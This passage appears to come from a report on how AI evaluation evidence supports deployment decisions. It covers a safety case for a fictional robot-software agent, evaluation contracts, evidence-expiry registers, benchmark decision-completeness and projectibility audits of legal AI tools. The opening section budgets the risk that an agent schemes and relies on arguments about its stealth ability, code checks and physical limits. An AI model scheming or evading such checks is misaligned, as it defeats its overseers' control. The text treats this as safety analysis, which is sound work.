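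Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write software for robots that work beside people. Their main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, which they define as any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. They assign a quarter of that risk, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. Supporting that figure with a clean record alone would take about 120,000 three-month periods.

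The team kept the inability argument as one of three supports for the part of the claim about product code, but expects to remove it. The other two are checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots. Neither requires the agent to be incapable of scheming, so both could still hold after an upgrade that invalidated the inability argument. The checks would still need new tests, since a more capable agent might write code with faults that are harder to find. The claim also covers any update to the agent during the three months, including updates that nobody can have tested yet. In the end, the team asked only whether RobotCorp should fund more work on the case, not whether it should deploy the agent.

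### Evaluation contracts and evidence that expires

Two proposals from 2026 would make it harder to use evidence outside its scope. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an *evaluation contract*, which starts from the claim someone wants to make and sets out the requirements the evidence must meet. The contract states what ability the measurement represents, how many opportunities for failure there were, which conditions the claim covers, how people recorded the events, and who controls the data and the comparison.

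The main example is driverless cars. California required companies to report how often their test cars' self-driving systems disengaged. The reports describe each company's testing, but companies chose different roads and strategies, so a lower rate does not show that one company's cars are safer. A contract would have made anyone ranking the companies state how they accounted for those differences.

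*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) focuses on what happens after a test. Its "Evidence Validity Register" gives each piece of evidence an owner, a review date and, where needed, an expiry date. It also records the exact configuration tested and the components the result depends on. When a component changes, a default table determines what happens to the evidence.

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
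|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" cannot support new decisions until someone repeats the test, and can support the existing approval only until a deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again.

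Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A separate server is meant to block refunds above a limit, and the company will accept a failure rate of at most 10%. No over-limit refund gets through in 25 forced attempts, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim that the server meets the 10% threshold remains unresolved. After engineers add an independent check, none gets through in 60 attempts, which lowers the upper bound to 6% and supports the claim. A major change to the model then invalidates that evidence, but a small patch to its standing instructions does not.

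In DeepMind's case, a contract would have been most useful before the tests, when it could have required the researchers to define severe harm and name the system they were assessing. A register would have been more useful afterwards, because the stealth results depend critically on the model, and even a minor update would have needed a retest, whether or not four months had passed.

The register works only if people declare the right dependencies and judge the size of a change correctly. If Waymo's evidence about school buses had not listed the cars' prediction software as a dependency, the register would have left that evidence in force after the release that led to the violations. Developers also cannot always tell whether a change to a model is minor, because a little extra training may have unexpected effects. Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not add up the effects of many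 small patches either. Google partly avoids this problem by comparing a model with the last fully assessed version.

Neither proposal has a record of use. Lin and colleagues describe their contract as conceptual and leave working procedures to future research. Srivastava's register exists only as a demonstration script, and he says nobody has tested whether it improves decisions or whether teams would have the resources to maintain it.

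## Two proposals for checking whether a score supports a decision

Evaluation contracts and evidence registers help people avoid using evidence outside its scope, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is enough for a particular decision. Two proposals from 2026 offer ways to check this. One is a mathematical condition that researchers can test on data, and the other is a written audit of the steps between a test result and its use.

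### When a score settles a decision

Suppose two products have identical test results, but a buyer should accept one and reject the other. The results cannot settle the decision. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this idea into a general condition with three functions, which are rules that give one output for each input:

- E gives the evidence that a benchmark records about each candidate, such as a score.
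- D gives the right action for each candidate, such as "accept" or "reject".
- φ (phi) gives an action for each possible piece of evidence. It is the decision rule the buyer is looking for.

The benchmark is complete for the decision if there is some φ for which

D = φ∘E.

The circle means that we apply E first and then φ. For every candidate s, D(s) = φ(E(s)), so applying the rule to the evidence always gives the right action.

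Such a rule exists exactly when candidates with the same evidence always need the same action. Suppose the rule φ exists and candidates s and t have the same evidence, so E(s) = E(t). Then D(s) = φ(E(s)) = φ(E(t)) = D(t), so both need the same action. Conversely, suppose candidates with the same evidence always need the same action. For each value of the evidence, let φ give the action that the candidates with that evidence need. Then φ(E(s)) = D(s) for every candidate s, so the rule exists.

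So if even one group is *mixed*, meaning that its members need different actions, the evidence does not determine the right action in every case. In the invented example below, a clinic wants a chatbot that recognises at least 95% of its callers' emergencies, but the clinic has only exam scores to judge by.

| Chatbot | Exam score (E) | Emergencies recognised in use | Right action (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
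| 1 | 90 | 97% | Accept |
| 2 | 90 | 88% | Reject |
| 3 | 80 | 96% | Accept |
| 4 | 70 | 81% | Reject |

For these four chatbots, the clinic can decide based on a score of 80 or 70, but not on a score of 90. If it accepts both chatbots that scored 90, it gets an unsafe one, and if it rejects both, it loses the best of the four.

Further analysis of the scores cannot help, because a percentile, margin of error or probability of success calculated from the score alone would be the same for Chatbots 1 and 2. In general, let T = h(E) be any statistic calculated from the evidence. If some rule ψ (psi) turned T into the right action, then D = ψ(h(E)), so applying h and then ψ would be a φ, which the mixed group has already ruled out.

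The clinic needs new information, such as each chatbot's result on a set of recorded emergency calls. If Chatbot 1 passes and Chatbot 2 fails, their evidence becomes "90, pass" and "90, fail", and the conflict disappears. The answers to individual exam questions, which a total score leaves out, might also distinguish the chatbots.

The same evidence may be enough for one decision but not another. For example, the comparison of Epic's two sepsis models gave hospitals good reason to choose the second version, but it could not establish where each hospital should set its alert threshold.

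### Tests on synthetic data, chemicals and materials

Mansouri and Arai began with synthetic data, where they knew exactly what the benchmark left out. They used *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past errors to set the width of an interval so that it contains the true value a chosen share of the time, here 95%. The intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the response that the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for a different response that mattered in deployment. The method had worked correctly, but its guarantee covers only the quantity used to calibrate it. When they calibrated it on the deployment response, the intervals contained that response's true value 94.42% of the time.

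They also reached 94.91% without any deployment data, by widening each interval to allow for what the benchmark missed:

largest possible error = δ + R × g.

Here δ (delta) is the largest error in the benchmark's own measurements, and g is how strongly the deployment response depends on features the benchmark does not measure. R is how far those features can vary without changing the evidence. Suppose a product needs a deployment score above 50 and the estimate is 53. If δ is 1 and R × g is 5, the true score could be anywhere from 47 to 59. Even with no measurement error (δ = 0), the range would be 48 to 58, so we still could not tell whether the product meets the requirement.

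In the simulations, perfect measurements settled the decision for every candidate when g was 0, but for only 45.4% of candidates when g was 1. The model with the smallest benchmark error could also be a poor basis for decisions. In one comparison, it settled the decision for only 6 of its top 100 candidates, while a model with a larger error settled it for all of its top 100. Outside a simulation, someone has to estimate R and g, and if an estimate is too low, the intervals that use it will be too narrow.

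The next test used Tox21, a public collection of laboratory results on chemicals. The evidence was a compound's results in seven lab tests for effects on cell receptors, and the decision depended on an eighth, for activation of the protein p53. The seven results left the decision open for 97.9% of compounds, because those compounds belonged to mixed groups.

This figure overstates the problem, since a single exception makes even a large group mixed. Following the majority in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of new compounds, but that rate is low mostly because few compounds activate p53. The best rule using the seven tests made 85% as many errors as a rule that gave every compound the same answer.

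The size of the groups matters too. Mansouri and Arai sorted the materials in JARVIS, a public collection of materials data, into 20 groups of about 279 by a model's predictions. With these groups, the typical model settled no decisions. When they compared each material with only the ten closest to it, the typical model settled 27% of decisions. At the other extreme, a score with enough decimal places puts every candidate in its own group, so the condition holds trivially but doesn't help with a new candidate.

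The most striking result also came from JARVIS. The evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, which is related to its stability. The decision was whether the material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, was above 1 electronvolt. Following the majority among materials with similar predictions gave the wrong answer for 20.3% of materials. Deciding immediately only when all the similar materials agreed, and obtaining the band gap otherwise, reduced false decisions to 0.128%.

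Almost all of that improvement came from looking up the answer, because the method decided only 2.46% of the materials without a new measurement. In a similar test on Tox21, errors fell from 1.19% to 0.027%, but the method decided only 0.66% of the compounds immediately. Decisions made after a new measurement could not be wrong in these experiments, so every remaining error came from the few immediate decisions. About 5% of those were wrong in JARVIS and about 4% in Tox21. The 4% is higher than the majority policy's average error rate over all compounds. The Tox21 rule required at least 50 earlier compounds to agree, but 50 matching results are still compatible with an exception rate of up to 5.8%.

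This much measurement was worthwhile in JARVIS if one measurement cost less than 20.7% of what a false decision cost, and in Tox21 if it cost less than 1.18%. If a false decision costs $10,000, these limits are $2,070 and $118 per measurement.

The method can also choose what to measure next. In a separate test on 187 JARVIS materials, the measurement it selected settled 72.0% of decisions, compared with 15.1% for the alternative. The choice was easy because the selected measurement was another calculation of the band gap that had a correlation of 0.98 with the answer, while the alternative was the formation energy with random noise added.

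None of these tests involved language models. The remaining ones concerned materials for quantum devices and software that recognises handwritten digits. Most of the tests on real data paired evidence about one property with a decision about another, so a gap between the two was to be expected. The tests show that the method can detect such a gap and estimate what closing it would take, but they don't show how often buyers of AI systems overlook one.

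### Goodman's "grue" and the description of a result

To check the condition D = φ∘E, researchers need candidates whose right actions they already know, but buyers usually have to extend a result to cases that nobody has observed. In *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (July 2026), Brett Reynolds proposed the *projectibility audit*, a procedure for examining that extension. A result is *projectible* to new cases if there is good reason to extend it to them.

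The term comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains his best-known puzzle with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first examined after that time would be green under the first statement and blue under the second.

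We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words a language treats as basic. Suppose a language has "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" means blue if examined before that time and green otherwise. In that language, "green" would be defined as grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own reason for preferring "green" was that it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions.

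Test results raise a similar problem. If a model answers legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant documents, its answers fit both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions with the documents supplied". The two descriptions give different predictions only when the model has to find the documents itself, so a thousand more questions of the same kind would not show which is right. Entrenchment helps little, because the record of "legal reasoning" comes from predictions about people. Reynolds therefore concludes from Goodman only that evaluators should state which description they are extending and test the differences that could make it fail.

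### Why two sound studies may not form a chain

Some companies that sell legal-research tools made this kind of leap when they advertised "hallucination-free" citations on the grounds that their tools retrieve documents from a legal database and give them to a language model. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no evidence accompanying these claims, so they tested the tools on more than 200 legal queries. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly stated that a source supported it. The hallucination rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries.

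These rates are out of date because the tools dated from May 2024, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval did help, since GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of queries without it. But the vendors had inferred the tools' performance from their design, without checking their answers.

A chain of evidence can fail to support a conclusion even when people have tested every part. Reynolds gives the example of a model that answers 90% of legal test questions correctly and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measured how often the tool overlooks an important case. If it does so in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the drafts, one memo in five will still have a serious defect.

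The audit looks for gaps of this kind by describing both ends of each step in five fields: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. The table applies these fields to an invented law firm in Ontario that wants a research assistant for employment cases.

| Field | Developer's test | Firm's planned use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model, a legal database, a citation checker and a lawyer's review |
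| Population | Questions written for the test | Clients' requests on two employment-law issues |
| Conditions | Documents supplied | Live search of the firm's database |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Serious defect in the final memo |
| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns describe "legal tasks", but every field differs. Each difference needs its own evidence, or at least a good reason to think it is harmless.

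Sometimes all five fields match and the combined prediction is still wrong. Suppose two tools each write 100 drafts on the same requests. The tool with the higher test score produces 10 defective drafts and the other produces 40. Lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%, so the firm expects 1 defective memo from the higher-scoring tool and 4 from the other. But the lower-scoring tool's defects are all invented citations, which the lawyers always catch, while the higher-scoring tool's are all overlooked cases, and the lawyers catch only half of those. The higher-scoring tool then leaves 5 defective memos and the other leaves none. Both studies were accurate, but the prediction ranked the tools in the wrong order because it applied the average catch rate to both.

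Comparing the five fields would reveal this problem only if someone had thought to record the type of defect. Finding it requires knowing how the tools fail and what reviewers look for.

### The Ontario firm's own test

Reynolds continues the example with a local study, whose results are also invented. The firm considers two types of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should receive. It takes 200 past requests of each type, and two lawyers list the relevant authorities before seeing the tool's work. The tool writes one draft from its ordinary search results and another after the researchers add similar but irrelevant cases. Different lawyers review the two drafts.

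The firm decides in advance to accept the tool for a type of request only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect. In addition, no memo may contain a citation that leads nowhere.

| Request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
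| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | Ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period | Irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

The firm can therefore consider using the tool for termination clauses under ordinary conditions, as long as lawyers review every memo. It has learned little about how a later version of the model or database would perform. It has learned that human review works better on some topics than others. With ordinary search results, review removed 97% of the defective drafts on termination clauses but only 65% of those on notice periods.

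The study does not show that the developer's test predicts the quality of legal work. The firm tried only one tool, so the test score was the same for all 400 requests and could not explain why some memos failed. Researchers would have to try several tools on the same requests to examine the link between score and quality. The firm doesn't need that link, because it now bases its decision on direct evidence from its own work instead of the developer's score.

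### Does the audit add anything to Kane's approach?

Specialists in educational testing have long treated validity as a property of a particular use of a score. The best-known version is the *argument-based validity* of Michael Kane. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, divide his argument into four inferences. For a medical student's simulated procedure, they run as follows:

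1. The mark reflects what the student did (*scoring*).
2. The combined marks reflect performance across the whole test domain (*generalisation*).
3. Performance in the test reflects performance with real patients (*extrapolation*).
4. That performance is a sound basis for a decision, such as letting the student work unsupervised (*decision*).

Each inference rests on assumptions, and the testers have to state them, identify the most doubtful and collect evidence on those first.

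A critic could say that the projectibility audit merely repeats this. Kane already requires the whole argument to be coherent and complete, including the links between its parts. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, show how this works for an assessment of exercise physiology students, where the conclusion of each inference becomes the starting point for the next. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) had also applied argument-based validity to machine-learning benchmarks, beginning with a precise statement of the intended inference.

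Reynolds accepts that Kane's approach has no gap here and presents the audit as a specialised version of it, defending it on the grounds that AI evidence comes from separate organisations. Raymond and colleagues were designing one assessment, so they could write each claim to fit the next inference. An AI developer and a law firm do not plan their studies together, so whoever combines the results has to check whether they fit. Kane's warning that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link applies only if the inferences already connect.

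This defence is persuasive that a procedure is needed, but not that this one works well. Raymond and colleagues report that many users of Kane's approach in health education leave out assumptions or present only a single inference. A form with five fields might prevent such omissions, or people might fill it in just as carelessly. Nobody has compared decisions made with and without the audit, and Reynolds calls for that research. An evaluator can also keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes, which is why the firm in the example fixed its rules before seeing the results.

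### What each proposal requires, and from whom

The method of Mansouri and Arai requires many candidates with recorded evidence and known right actions. Chemists can often get these by running another test. There are usually too few competing AI products to form useful groups, but a company could treat individual replies as candidates. The evidence might be an automatic grader's mark for each reply, and the action might be to send the reply to a customer or withhold it. If experts reviewed a few thousand replies, the company could see which marks are enough to decide on and which replies a person still has to check. Outsiders rarely have such records, so developers and large users are best placed to do this.

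The audit needs no large data set at first, because comparing the five fields is mostly clerical work. It resembles filling in a BenchmarkCard but also examines how separate studies are connected. Listing what could go wrong requires expertise, and the local test requires cases. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 3% of memos are defective takes about 100 requests of each type, even if none of the resulting memos is defective. Reynolds suggests that a small firm could review some closed files, run the tool alongside ordinary work and record incidents, but this would justify only a narrower use. The audit does not replace stricter methods, such as transportability, for claims about causes.

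No organisation can complete the audit alone. The developer knows the exact model version, prompts, scoring rules and individual answers, but only the firm can sample its own requests and see which errors its lawyers miss. The firm also needs the developer to tell it about updates to the model or database.

Developers can make the work easier by keeping results for individual questions, because averages can hide large changes. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, while the median change on individual questions was 6.8 points. If a developer publishes only the average, a buyer cannot tell which questions became harder.

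The two proposals can also work together. In the Ontario example, the tool has the same benchmark score for both types of request, but the firm should consider it for one and reject it for the other, so the score leaves a mixed group. The audit identified the type of request as a difference worth testing, and adding it to the evidence settles the decision for ordinary searches.
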